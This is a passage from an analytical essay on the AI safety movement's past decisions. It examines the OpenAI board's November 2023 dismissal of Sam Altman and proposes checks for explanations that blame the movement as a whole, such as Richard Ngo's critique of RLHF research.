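| Thursday 16 November | Toner, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley sign the dismissal and name Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. She learns of it that evening |
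| Friday 17 November | The board announces the dismissal in a blog post and removes Greg Brockman as its chair. He resigns as president |
| Sunday 19 November | The board says it stands by its decision, and overnight it replaces Murati with an outsider, Emmett Shear |
| Monday 20 November | Sutskever publicly regrets his part. Staff are signing a letter that threatens a move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, and more than 750 eventually sign |
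| Tuesday 21 November | The board agrees to rehire Altman. Of the four who fired him, only D'Angelo stays on the board |

The directors made three choices that people usually judge together as "the firing": to remove Altman, to do it that week without warning staff or investors, and to say very little about why. They could have decided each one separately. For example, they could have removed him just as secretly but published a detailed explanation the same day.

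### Verdicts from the first week

The staff letter is the best record of how the firing looked from inside OpenAI at the time. The signatories told the directors that the process had "jeopardized all of this work" and that they lacked the competence to oversee the company. Part of this argument is circular, because by Monday the main danger to OpenAI was that its employees would leave, as the signatories were threatening to do. If Murati had told staff on Friday that she supported the decision, and most of them had stayed, the directors would have had the same grounds for removing Altman, but nobody could have cited a collapsing company as proof of their incompetence.

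The 750 signatures also shouldn't be counted as separate judgments that Altman should have kept his job. Murati signed first, although she had supplied much of the evidence against him. Sutskever signed a few days after voting to dismiss Altman, and later testified that he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Rosie Campbell, a policy researcher who signed, told the jury she had feared that OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety.

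Outsiders drew conclusions about the board's reasons from its clumsiness. The board had explained the firing badly, which made it easy to infer that it had no good reason for it. In *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board*, Marcus quotes the journalist Kara Swisher: "A clod of a board stays consistent to its cloddery". By Marcus's account, Swisher also thought the directors had no legitimate reason to question Altman's candour.

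Some early criticism didn't depend on the outcome. Fortune (2023) called the change "abrupt" on 18 November, before Altman was reinstated. A reviewer can therefore treat the suddenness as a fact about the decision and ask separately whether it was a fault.

Later news has distorted judgments in the other direction. In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI's exit agreements had put departing employees' shares at risk, and Altman said he hadn't known but should have (Fortune, 2024). Some people took that month's revelations as vindication of the old board. Such news may make it more likely that the directors had judged Altman correctly, but it can't show that they had investigated him properly, and there is no public evidence that they knew about the agreements when they fired him.

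### What the later evidence shows about time and preparation

In December 2023 OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the firing. Two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, oversaw the work, according to OpenAI (2023). The lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, but OpenAI published only a summary of their findings, in March 2024.

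According to that summary, the directors acted "on an abridged timeframe", gave key stakeholders no notice, did not conduct a full inquiry and gave Altman no chance to respond. They expected the firing to ease management problems and didn't foresee that it would destabilise the company. WilmerHale also found that they had acted within their broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

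That last phrase means only that the board didn't have to fire him, though it can sound like an acquittal. Boards properly make many decisions they aren't required to make.

Because the new board had just endorsed Altman's return, it had some interest in making its predecessor look careless, so findings that favour the old directors are more credible. One is that their public statement on the Friday accurately gave their reasons. Another, which Taylor described to reporters, is that they acted in good faith (OODA Loop, 2024). The summary's word "abridged" is harder to use, because the summary omits how long the directors took and how long they should have taken. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified at the trial that the public never learned what the investigation had really found (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026).

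The summary also undermines the theory that the board acted hastily because it feared AGI was imminent. WilmerHale found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner says that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes. This is compatible with the finding, because her complaint is that the inaccurate information stopped the directors from doing their job.

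Sutskever gave the most direct evidence of haste in his deposition on 1 October 2025. When a lawyer for OpenAI asked whether the process had been correct, he said it "was rushed". Asked why, he said the board was inexperienced "in board matters". He was one of the four people who made the decision, so he was criticizing his own conduct. But he said this almost two years after the firing had failed, when he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers.

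Sutskever's answers about what he did are more useful than his verdict. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but had waited until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. He then wrote a 52-page memo at the request of the independent directors (D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner). Murati supplied most or all of its screenshots. He didn't check the memo's claims with the other colleagues it named because, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He also hadn't expected employees to feel strongly about the firing either way.

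Toner testified to similar gaps. Field and Lopatto (2026) reported that neither Altman nor Brockman had been able to give his side, the board hadn't pulled their personnel files, and it had no input from Microsoft or any other investor or customer.

One director had considered firing Altman for a year, and the group had discussed it seriously for about three weeks. They had time to investigate but used little of it to do so. If Sutskever is right to blame inexperience, more time alone might not have helped. But inexperience may be only part of the explanation. His memo named at least two colleagues the directors should talk to, and he recalled no discussion of doing so, so the board apparently didn't follow up.

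### Removing Altman

The directors could judge some of the evidence against Altman without further inquiry. In October 2023, after Toner published a paper that criticised OpenAI, Altman tried to have her removed from the board. Directors compared notes and concluded that he had misrepresented McCauley's view of the removal. McCauley called the claim that she wanted Toner gone "absolutely false", according to a New York Times report quoted in *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman had earlier told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

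If these accounts are right, the directors could tell they had been misled without a personnel file. They were in a stronger position than the Trans Union directors, who knew their company well but had never looked into what it was worth. But Altman has said he significantly disagrees with Toner's recollection, and the notes that directors compared are not public.

The evidence about how Altman managed people was weaker. Murati had sent him a list of complaints in September 2022, more than a year before the firing, so she can't have invented them afterwards to explain it. The passages Field quotes concern panic, shifting priorities and going behind her back, which are faults in a chief executive but not obviously grounds for dismissal. Other claims in Sutskever's memo were third-hand. He wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour.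 Sutskever heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, and he didn't check with that executive. Y Combinator's co-founder Paul Graham said in 2024 that the firm had only asked Altman to choose between running it and running OpenAI.

Calling Graham would have been easy in most investigations, but here it could well have alerted Altman. The directors could instead have left the claim out of their reasoning or asked the two colleagues the memo recommended.

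Hearing Altman's side might have changed the directors' choice of remedy more than their judgment of his conduct. They could have given him a formal warning, taken away his board seat, or put him on leave while outside lawyers investigated. No published document compares these options with dismissal. Toner says that Altman could always produce an innocent explanation for any single incident, which suggests why the directors might have rejected the milder options.

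The directors who wanted Altman gone may also have had a deadline, because they could have lost their majority while waiting for a full inquiry. There is no public sign that they discussed it in these terms. They held four of the six board seats. If Altman had succeeded in removing Toner, their majority would have shrunk to three against two, and one new director on his side would have produced a tie. Sutskever, one of the four, testified that he had at one point supported asking Toner to leave.

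The record is not enough to judge this first choice. The directors' loss of trust looks genuine and at least partly well founded, but whether dismissal was a reasonable bet depends on the alternatives they considered and on what they thought OpenAI would be like without Altman. The most useful evidence would be WilmerHale's full report and the directors' notes from October. Removing Altman will look much more reasonable if the notes show that he deceived directors about each other's views, and premature if they show only a misunderstanding.

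### Acting that Friday, in secret

Toner defended the secrecy in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said that as soon as Altman had "any inkling" of the plan, he would do everything in his power to undermine the board, so the directors told almost no one except their lawyers. Sutskever gave a similar reason for not showing Altman the memo, saying that Altman "would just find a way" to make the discussions "disappear".

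Both directors described this fear after Altman had defeated them, when it was bound to look justified. Sutskever's actions beforehand are better evidence of what he believed than anything he said later. He sent his memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak.

*An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview* concludes that events proved the board right to worry, but they proved this only in part. Altman's return shows that he could rally staff and investors after a public dismissal, and the secrecy did not prevent that. The case for secrecy depends on whether he could have stopped the vote if he had known about it. He probably had a fair chance, because Sutskever changed sides within days, and a change before the vote would have split the board three against three.

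This is a good reason not to tell Microsoft or the staff in advance. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed Altman as soon as he heard and offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI, so telling him a week earlier would have risked the plan.

It's a weaker reason for acting on 17 November. Suppose that the firing had a 30% chance of lasting if the board acted that Friday, a 60% chance after another week of preparation, and a 10% chance if Altman found out first. If *L* is the chance of a leak during the extra week, waiting gives the firing a chance of

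(1 − *L*) × 60% + *L* × 10%

which is better than 30% as long as *L* is below 60%. If the extra week would have raised the chance only from 30% to 40%, the threshold falls to 33%. These figures are invented, but the board's own experience bears on *L*. The directors had kept their discussions secret for about three weeks. With a 60% risk of a leak each week they would have managed that only about 6% of the time, and with a 33% risk about 30% of the time. So the case for waiting is strong if preparation would have helped a lot, and uncertain if it would have helped a little.

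The directors could have asked Murati before the announcement whether she would publicly support the decision, and what she would need in order to do so. This probably would have helped a lot, and it didn't require confiding in anyone new, because they were relying on her to run the company and had to tell her beforehand anyway. According to Toner, Murati didn't want the interim job unless the board could "legitimize" the firing, and didn't see that her own support would do that. In testimony that Field quotes, Toner said that Murati was watching the wind and "didn't realize that she was the wind". That is a sharp criticism of Murati, but it also describes a misunderstanding that the board could have discovered before the announcement. Murati disputes that she supported the firing at all, which is another reason to have asked her. If she had said no, the board could have looked for someone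 else before acting, instead of replacing her two days later.

Murati could also have told the directors how staff were likely to react. The board could therefore have tested the mistaken forecast Sutskever described, that employees wouldn't feel strongly. Many employees were about to make money by selling shares to investors in a tender offer, which gave them a financial reason to want the company stable. Waiting until the sale was over might have reduced their resistance, but letting investors buy shares while secretly planning to dismiss the chief executive could have caused legal trouble. Nobody has said publicly whether the directors considered either point.

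Messages from early November could strengthen the board's defence if they showed that the directors had estimated the risk of a leak, or that something had happened that week to raise it, such as a new attempt to remove Toner. Advice from the board's lawyers to move quickly would also help. The defence would be weaker if the lawyers had asked for more time, or if the directors had chosen the date simply because all four were free to sign.

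On the evidence now available, the directors made a reasonable bet in keeping the plan from staff and investors, but they rushed by acting that Friday. They had no known outside deadline that week, and they skipped a conversation that could have changed what they did. Evidence that a leak was imminent would reverse the judgment about timing.

### Explaining so little

The evidence on the third choice depends least on anyone's memory, because the board's statements survive. On Friday the directors wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in The Verge, 2026). On Sunday they wrote that his "lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company. They gave no example in either statement. In their letter, staff complained that the board had never provided written evidence despite many requests.

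Later testimony supports this. Altman said the directors wouldn't tell him anything beyond the charge about candour, and that he warned them a blog post was "a terrible way to execute it" (Lopatto and Field, 2026). Nadella testified that he asked for a reason and never received a full explanation (Yahoo Finance, *Microsoft CEO Says He Was Never Given 'Clarity'*). Murati said the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". All three had sided against the board by the end of that weekend, but the documents support them on this point.

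Secrecy can't excuse the board's lack of an explanation. The directors and their lawyers could have drafted one without telling anyone else, and they no longer needed to keep the plan secret once they had announced the firing.

They may have had other reasons for saying little. Executives had confided in them, and naming incidents could have exposed who had talked. Accusing a chief executive of lying also risks a lawsuit, and Altman's texts to Murati that weekend mention possible suits against him too. Individual examples might also have sounded trivial to people who had not lived through the pattern that convinced the four of them. Toner's best-known example is that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview* accepts this but doubts that it shows misconduct, because OpenAI had expected a minor launch of a model that was already available.

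These are reasons to be careful about what to publish, but they don't explain why the board had nothing more persuasive ready for the few people whose support it needed most. It could have shown Nadella and the senior executives some of the evidence in confidence on Friday afternoon. It could also have announced an outside investigation, which would have given staff a reason to wait for the details.

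There is clearer evidence that the Friday announcement was "rushed" than that the choice of date was, because preparing an explanation would have taken a few days and added little risk of a leak. Haste is a poor explanation for the silence that followed. By Sunday the directors had been asked repeatedly for specifics and had seen the effects of refusing, yet their second statement was as vague as the first. Legal caution, loyalty to their sources and inexperience are all possible causes, and knowing what their lawyers advised that weekend would help to distinguish them. If the cause was inexperience, as Sutskever believes, more time would have helped the board less than an adviser who had been through a disputed dismissal and who asked, before anyone signed, what the board was going to tell the staff.

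## How to test explanations that blame the whole movement

Critics often use a single cause to explain the 2017 grant, Altman's firing, ChatGPT and the founding of Anthropic, even though the grant and the firing were six years apart and went wrong in different ways. They argue that the movement panicked about AGI, wanted power, or trusted the wrong people. Any of these could be true, but a cause broad enough to cover every decision is hard to check, because almost anything that happens will seem to fit it.

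### How one story absorbs many decisions

An explanation that would fit the opposite outcome equally well doesn't explain what happened. Nassim Taleb gives an example in *The Black Swan* (2007), where he introduced the term "narrative fallacy" for how hard people find it to look at a series of facts without weaving an explanation into them. On the day Saddam Hussein was captured in December 2003, Bloomberg News reported early in the afternoon that US Treasury bonds had risen and that the capture might not curb terrorism. Half an hour later the bonds had fallen, and Bloomberg explained that the capture had made riskier investments more attractive.

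Explanations of AI safety decisions can also be stretched to fit opposite choices. For example, a critic who believes that researchers were chasing prestige can say they published a discovery for fame, or kept it secret to give their company an advantage.

Extra detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to be true. Someone might argue that researchers feared AGI was near, that this fear drew them into AI companies, that their work there sped up AI, that nobody else would have done it, and that the world is worse off as a result. If each step has an 80% chance of being true given the steps before it, the whole story has about a 33% chance of being true.

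A long list of decisions also makes it easier to find examples that fit a single explanation. If fear of a deadline distorted ten of forty contested decisions, an essayist can describe those ten accurately and still leave readers believing that fear explains the other thirty.

### Five checks

A reviewer can put any explanation of this kind through the same checks.

1. Name the people and the period. "The movement acted out of fear" is too vague to be wrong. "These five people at OpenAI acted out of fear between 2018 and 2020" could be wrong, so it is worth investigating.
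2. Find something that the story predicts and a rival story doesn't. AI companies paid sincere and insincere researchers equally well, so high pay does little to show which they were.
3. Look for contrary cases. These include people who had the same fear or ambition but chose differently, and people who had neither but made the same choice.
4. Check the counterfactual. Even people with bad motives did little damage if others would have done the same thing a month later.
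5. Find out who said it beforehand. A pattern that critics described before the outcome deserves more trust than one that people noticed only afterwards.

### Ngo's charge against alignment researchers

Richard Ngo's 2026 sequence of posts is the most detailed attempt to explain a decade of AI safety work with one story. In *What just happened?*, he argues that alignment researchers planned to improve AI's safety faster than its capabilities but did the reverse.

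Much of Ngo's evidence concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike had each proposed ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, but their engineering work was mostly on RLHF. That work began with simple agents in toy environments and led to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Ngo thinks that a far-sighted person who cared only about making AI more capable would have done much the same.

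He tells a similar story about WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI project that let a language model browse the internet. He remembers its leader, John Schulman, arguing that models would be more honest if they could look things up, and says such reasons persuaded several alignment researchers to join. A researcher who was around the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT drew many billions of dollars into AI.

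Ngo suspects that such arguments were mostly rationalisations, even if some were good ex ante, partly because they conflicted with each other. People defended speeding up one ingredient of AI progress by assuming that shortages of other ingredients would limit the harm. Different people did this for algorithms, investment and public awareness, until almost every ingredient had someone who wanted to speed it up. Each argument might have been reasonable alone, but they couldn't all be right. This is fair evidence of a collective mistake but weaker evidence about any one person's motives, because the people who defended investment weren't always the people who defended better algorithms.

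Ngo includes himself in the criticism. While writing the post, he reread an older one by Adam Shimi that questioned the community's attitude to AI companies, and found that he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he was afraid of alienating OpenAI, but he is relying on memory for that, while the vote was recorded at the time.

### Who belongs in the story, and what it predicts

Ngo names many individuals, so his account does better on the first check than most. He also admits that MIRI, an early AI safety research institute, hardly seems to have followed the plan he describes. But his account still shifts on who belongs to the movement. He cites a $400 million investment to relieve a bottleneck in making chips as one sign that AI safety people pursue whatever speeds up AI most. The investment came from Situational Awareness, a fund run by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner.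 One commenter objected that the fund doesn't represent people in AI safety. Another replied that the fund's research director, Carl Shulman, used to work at MIRI. Both have a point, so a reviewer should decide who counts as part of the movement before looking at what they did.

Grouping people can also hide their disagreements. In his book *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby writes that the aggressive scaling favoured by Dario Amodei, Irving and Christiano set off a race. But Christiano told Ngo that he hadn't supported scaling up GPT-2, the model Mallaby was discussing.

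If researchers followed prestige, we would expect them to stay at the prestigious companies. A commenter pointed out that Christiano and another OpenAI researcher, Jacob Hilton, left for a small organisation that works on alignment theory. Ngo answered that returns diminish after a few years at an AI company, so their leaving isn't very inconsistent with his model. His answer has the same weakness as the Bloomberg headlines, because prestige now explains both staying and leaving. A stricter version would predict that people leave only after collecting most of the rewards. Christiano left in early 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT made OpenAI famous, which counts against that version in his case.

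His departure doesn't clear everyone else. A reviewer could list every alignment researcher at the three companies in 2020, then record who left, when, and what they gave up.

### How much difference RLHF made

Christiano (2023) defended his RLHF work in a LessWrong post two months after ChatGPT's release. He argued that researchers needed to try the simple method before they could make much progress on harder problems, and that more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, rely on the same techniques. He also thought others would have developed RLHF once it became profitable. He roughly guessed that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by only days.

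Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on Christiano's post. He thought that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT's effect was comparable to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano gave more weight to the fact that ordinary people could easily talk to ChatGPT and that few had noticed how good language models already were. He expected that training on examples of good conversations, without RLHF, would have had a similar effect.

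Habryka and Christiano disagreed less once they put numbers on their claims. Habryka estimated annual AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion was 2% to 5% of the total, which Christiano found plausible. Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka guessed eight to sixteen. Habryka also attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, so by his figures RLHF accounted for at least four to eight weeks. Both men made these guesses early in the investment boom. Ngo notes that AI investment accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, so a similar exchange today might start from higher estimates.

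Ngo thinks Christiano understated RLHF's importance. OpenAI had reported that its human raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model. Beth Barnes, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that the smaller model had been trained to please raters, so their preference probably exaggerates the improvement. Ngo later agreed that the real improvement could be considerably smaller, but he still thought Christiano should have discussed the result, if only to explain why it was misleading.

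It is easier to investigate whether someone else would soon have built RLHF. Habryka observed that the only other laboratory with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees. Ngo adds that Irving, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, led the development of DeepMind's RLHF chatbot, Sparrow. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, later admitted that he had expected the method to fail because it seemed too easy. This evidence favours Ngo, because three apparently separate efforts drew on the same small group and the head of a rival laboratory hadn't seen RLHF's potential. It shows that outsiders were slow to start, but not how long they would have taken once chatbots became profitable.

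The size of the harm also depends on what the movement is compared with. One commenter thought that alignment was further ahead, at today's level of AI capability, than it would have been if the AI safety movement had never existed. Another thought it would have been even further ahead if the movement's members had refused to work on capabilities. Both could be right. Critics who accuse the movement of achieving the opposite of its goals are usually making the second comparison, although the accusation sounds like the first.

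Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to supervise advanced AI, said that he would have made the same choices as Christiano, so he should change course if those choices had made things worse. But he wanted a careful accounting of the benefits first. He suggested, for example, that current AI systems could have been much more destructive, or could have reasoned in ways that people can't read. Ngo replied that nobody can evaluate such counterfactuals reliably and that much of the good news was luck.

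Ngo wants people to treat appeals to hard-to-check counterfactuals as rationalisations unless the speaker has shown unusual integrity. That may be a sensible precaution when choosing whom to fund, but it can't show that someone was rationalising in 2018. A sincere person weighing a risky project would also have had to consider what would happen without it.

### Old records that changed the argument

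Ngo wrote that Amodei was unwilling to hold back even the scaling laws paper, which showed how predictably language models improve with size. He retracted the claim after a commenter replied that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months.

Another commenter recalled that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder and a severe critic of most alignment research, had publicly praised the RLHF paper. Ngo said this surprised him and moved him somewhat towards thinking RLHF had been "a reasonable bet at the time" that only looks bad in hindsight. A third person then explained that Yudkowsky had been discussing a later paper on summarising text, which he liked because the researchers had realised that too much optimisation would break their method and had measured how much was too much. So a harsh critic saw good safety research in this line of work, but his praise doesn't show that he endorsed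 RLHF as a strategy.

There is less evidence that people objected to WebGPT beforehand. A commenter who had worked on reinforcement learning at OpenAI remembered telling everyone involved that web access was obviously a poor way to make models honest. If that memory is accurate, someone did raise the objection at the time, but the recollection dates from 2026.

### Which replies the record can test

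Some people who replied to Ngo agree that researchers sped up AI but disagree with him about why. A commenter on the first post in his sequence proposed that advancing capabilities was easier than advancing alignment, and that warning people about AGI was bound to attract some who wanted to build it. If so, capabilities could have advanced more than alignment even if everyone was sincere. A team that splits its time evenly between two problems may make five times as much progress on one just because it is easier.

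*Did the alignment community underestimate its power* argues that no better route was clearly open. Even if OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had agreed to slow down together, rivals would have been close behind. On one index of AI capabilities, Meta's best model was one point behind Anthropic's in July 2024, and xAI's Grok 4 matched OpenAI's o3 a year later. These figures are a good reason to doubt that the three companies could have stopped the race by themselves in 2024, but they are much weaker evidence about 2019, before ChatGPT led other companies to spend so heavily.

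| Reply | Records that could test it | What would stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities were easier to advance | Project proposals and staffing, to show how much effort went into each problem | Whether more effort on alignment would have paid off |
| RLHF was a first step towards better methods | Research plans from 2017 to 2021, and the people and computing power that the later steps received | Whether those methods will work on far more capable systems |
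| Others would have built RLHF anyway | Plans from 2020 to 2022 at companies with no former OpenAI staff | How quickly they would have finished |
| No better route was open | Proposals for joint commitments, and the replies they received | The result of a campaign that nobody tried |

The second reply has already been partly tested. Ngo knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to develop more principled methods of supervision, and neither went very far. Christiano says he expected such methods to show interesting results on models about a hundred times smaller than the ones they turned out to need. If his 2018 research plans contain that expectation, the missing follow-up looks more like a wrong forecast than a pretext. If they hardly mention the later steps, Ngo's suspicion becomes more plausible.

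### Steps not taken

Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, says that "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken," which is a difficulty for anyone who tries to reward restraint. At a retreat in early 2023, his group discussed why language models were bad at long tasks and how to improve them, for example by giving them space to write out their reasoning. The group saw these ideas as easy ways to make AI more capable, so it wrote nothing about them and went back to other research. Kulveit says the group then struggled to keep staff and raise money, whereas publishing might have made its members richer and better known.

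Studying only products also distorts the history of the movement. A reviewer can easily find the researchers who built WebGPT, but not those who had a similar idea and dropped it. If thirty people had the chance to speed up AI and ten took it, the reviewer will find only those ten and may conclude that everyone in AI safety behaves that way. The twenty who didn't are the contrary cases that the reviewer needs for the third check.

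Crediting restraint is hard, however, because anyone can claim to have suppressed a brilliant idea. One commenter suggested publishing a hash of the idea, then revealing the idea once somebody else publishes it. Another had considered this, but found that writing up an idea well enough to prove its value took too much work. A third doubted that ideas are worth much, since most of the difficulty is in making them succeed. Checking notes from the 2023 retreat would take less work and could show that the group had the ideas early, though not that publishing them would have changed anything.

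### What dated forecasts settle

In December 2025, Yudkowsky started a dispute about Open Philanthropy's past. He believed it had overestimated how long powerful AI would take to arrive and underestimated the danger, and that these views had guided its funding. He asked people to check this before he built a larger criticism on it. His complaint is almost the opposite of the charge that fear of imminent AGI made the movement hasty.

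That argument could have gone on indefinitely if it had relied on people's memories, but Open Philanthropy's staff had published numbers. Most are about "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

| Forecaster and year | Chance of transformative AI by 2036 | Squared error if it arrives by then | Squared error if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
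| Holden Karnofsky, 2016 | At least 10% | At most 0.81 | At least 0.01 |
| Ajeya Cotra, 2020 | About 15% | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Ajeya Cotra, 2022 | About 35% | 0.42 | 0.12 |

Cotra's 2020 report estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2050, and two years later she moved that date to about 2040. A reviewer therefore can't defend Open Philanthropy's staff by saying they expected transformative AI in the 2020s, or criticize them for ruling it out, since they gave an early arrival at least a one in ten chance. These were individuals' estimates, so the reviewer would also need grant files to show that the estimates influenced funding.

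A critic who claims to have known better also needs a dated forecast. Ngo remembers a 2019 talk at DeepMind in which Leike argued that AGI was about six years away. Ngo considers this view closer to the truth than almost anyone else's, but still "literally wrong", because Leike and Amodei had expected AGI to exist by now. Anyone who remembers only Leike's expectation of fast progress, or only the missed date, will give him too much or too little credit.

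A dated plan helps in the same way. *Have We Already Lost?*, a post from April 2026, reviews a plan for AI safety written in 2024. With a written plan, a reviewer can mark which assumptions held without asking anyone what they used to believe. Ngo had to reconstruct the plan he accuses people of abandoning, so there is more room to dispute who ever held it.

### What people in the field named as mistakes

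Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* and asked whether the community had made any big mistakes. Some named several.

| Mistake | Number who raised it |
|---|---|
| Relying too much on abstract theory | 9 |
| Being too insular | 8 |
| Communicating badly with outsiders | 6 |
| Helping to create the leading AI companies | 5 |
| Deferring to a few prominent thinkers | 4 |
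| Calling for a pause in AI development | 3 |
| Neglecting the public and government policy | 3 |

Urgency isn't among the main themes. The closest answer came from the five interviewees who thought the existence of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic was probably bad, partly because competition between them might encourage carelessness. But McLean asked an open question and counted the people who raised each theme, so others may have believed that haste had done damage and mentioned something else first.

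The answers also conflict. Some interviewees thought that campaigners sounded too extreme, while another thought that people were too afraid to say plainly that AI might take over. Three thought calling for a pause was a mistake, and one supported a pause. A single flaw in the movement's character could not easily explain both sides of these disagreements.

The 17 also do not represent the whole field. *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture of AI risk?* reports other results from the same interviews, and in a discussion of it, a reader argued that the group was too close to Open Philanthropy and its allies. People who depend on a funder may be slower to call its grants mistakes. McLean's results are useful evidence of what these insiders regretted in 2024, but only records of particular decisions can show whether their diagnoses were right.

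### What would show that urgency did the damage

Urgency, incentives and honest error can all lead to the same bad decision, so a reviewer needs evidence that distinguishes them. If urgency was the cause, people who expected AGI soon should have skipped more inquiries than equally senior colleagues who expected it later. If incentives were the cause, mistakes should be more common where people stood to gain money or status, regardless of when they expected AGI. If honest error was the cause, people should have made reasonable inquiries, recorded forecasts that proved wrong, and changed course when they found out.

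The evidence so far suggests that urgency played a smaller role than critics usually claim. Open Philanthropy made the 2017 grant with a 20-year horizon. Ngo recalls that almost nobody at DeepMind except the co-founder Shane Legg was sympathetic to Leike's six-year forecast, yet the company began building large language models the following year. Mallaby attributes that change largely to Irving, who warned his new colleagues that they were falling behind. Fear of losing to a rival is also a kind of urgency, but it doesn't require any belief about when AGI will arrive, and telling people to relax about their forecasts wouldn't remove it.

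A company willing to open its files could test the explanation. Suppose a reviewer finds 30 decisions to start or speed up a project. In 15 of them, the person in charge had recorded that they expected AGI within five years, and in the other 15, a later date. If the first group skipped an easy and relevant inquiry 12 times and the second group 5 times, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in forty times. The reviewer would still have to compare people with similar jobs and rewards, because those who expect AGI soon may also seek out the most powerful positions. Each forecast would also have to predate the project, because someone who already wants to build a model quickly has a reason to believe that time is short.
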